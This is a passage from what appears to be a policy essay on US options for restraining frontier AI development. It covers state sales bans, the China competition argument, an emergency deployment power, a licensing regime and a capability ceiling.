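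If Congress does nothing, states can go further alone. Few state legislatures have anything like the filibuster, and Democrats won full control of six more states in November. A state can't inspect data centres elsewhere, but it can set conditions on what companies sell within its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs bred in cramped pens, wherever the farm was. California might similarly ban the sale of models trained without a permit, and leaving such a large market would be expensive for developers. However, the justices disagreed about how much a state may burden interstate trade, and a rule that slowed a national industry would test that limit much more than a rule about pork.

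### The argument about China

Johnson said in September that the United States cannot have a moratorium on AI development, "because then we will lose our edge to China". Senators faced no similar argument over drug safety. If the FDA slowed American drug companies, foreign companies gained some sales, but their governments gained no military advantage.

The strength of the argument depends on how long a restriction lasts. In the earlier calculation, a rival that starts six months behind takes eighteen months to overtake a leader slowed by a third. A ceiling that bound only American developers for several years would give such a rival enough time. A 135-day emergency order would use up at most four and a half months of the six-month lead, so the rival would still be behind when it ended. Supporters of restraint can add that export controls limit the chips Chinese developers can get, and that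 developers who copy American models would slow down along with them. Neither reply holds indefinitely, because Chinese chips are improving and nobody knows how fast the followers could advance alone.

An agreement with China would answer the objection better. Trump claimed on 14 September that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios. iDNES.cz reports that the two presidents agreed that safety measures are needed. These agreements show that Beijing is willing to talk, which weakens the claim that restraint must always be one-sided. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits AI training, and a limit would require inspections or shared hardware that neither side has accepted.

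### An emergency power, a licence and a ceiling

An emergency power comes closest to meeting the conditions. Bipartisan bills propose one, an existing department could exercise it, and the industry has partly accepted the idea. Lau and colleagues note that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Trump might sign such a bill because it would give the power to his own Commerce Secretary, who used export controls in much the same way in June. The strongest evidence against passage is that the Senate talks stalled in September even though Thune, the Republican majority leader, was one of the negotiators. Trump also says he already has "tremendous" power over these companies, so he may see no need for a statute that limits how he uses it.

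A licence would also require Congress to build an agency able to review training runs. Supporters would have to win over the developers, who have mostly backed away from licensing since 2023, or defeat them. They can point out that licensing once had a Republican sponsor, in Hawley and Blumenthal's framework, and can cite the Annenberg finding about Republican voters. But Trump's order on model reviews disclaimed mandatory licensing, which suggests he would veto a bill that required it. Short of a disaster, a federal licence looks unlikely before he leaves office in January 2029.

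The ceiling has the most unmet conditions, because it would also have to overcome the argument about China. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would bar models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist, and he, Sanders, Casar and El-Sayed form a recognisable group. Their best evidence of public support is that voters in some towns approved outright bans on data centres, but a vote against a noisy data centre nearby is much easier to win than a vote to forgo better medicines. Waiting for a new president would also work against anyone who wants a slower pace, because at 14 points a year the frontier would rise by about 30 points on Epoch AI's index before January 2029.

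A serious disaster could change these political conditions within months. If Congress followed the pattern of 1958 and 1962, it would probably pass something close to the bill nearest completion, which today would be an emergency power with audits attached. But Congress added the most important rule in the 1938 law, safety review before sale, only after the deaths, when somebody at the FDA knew what to ask for.
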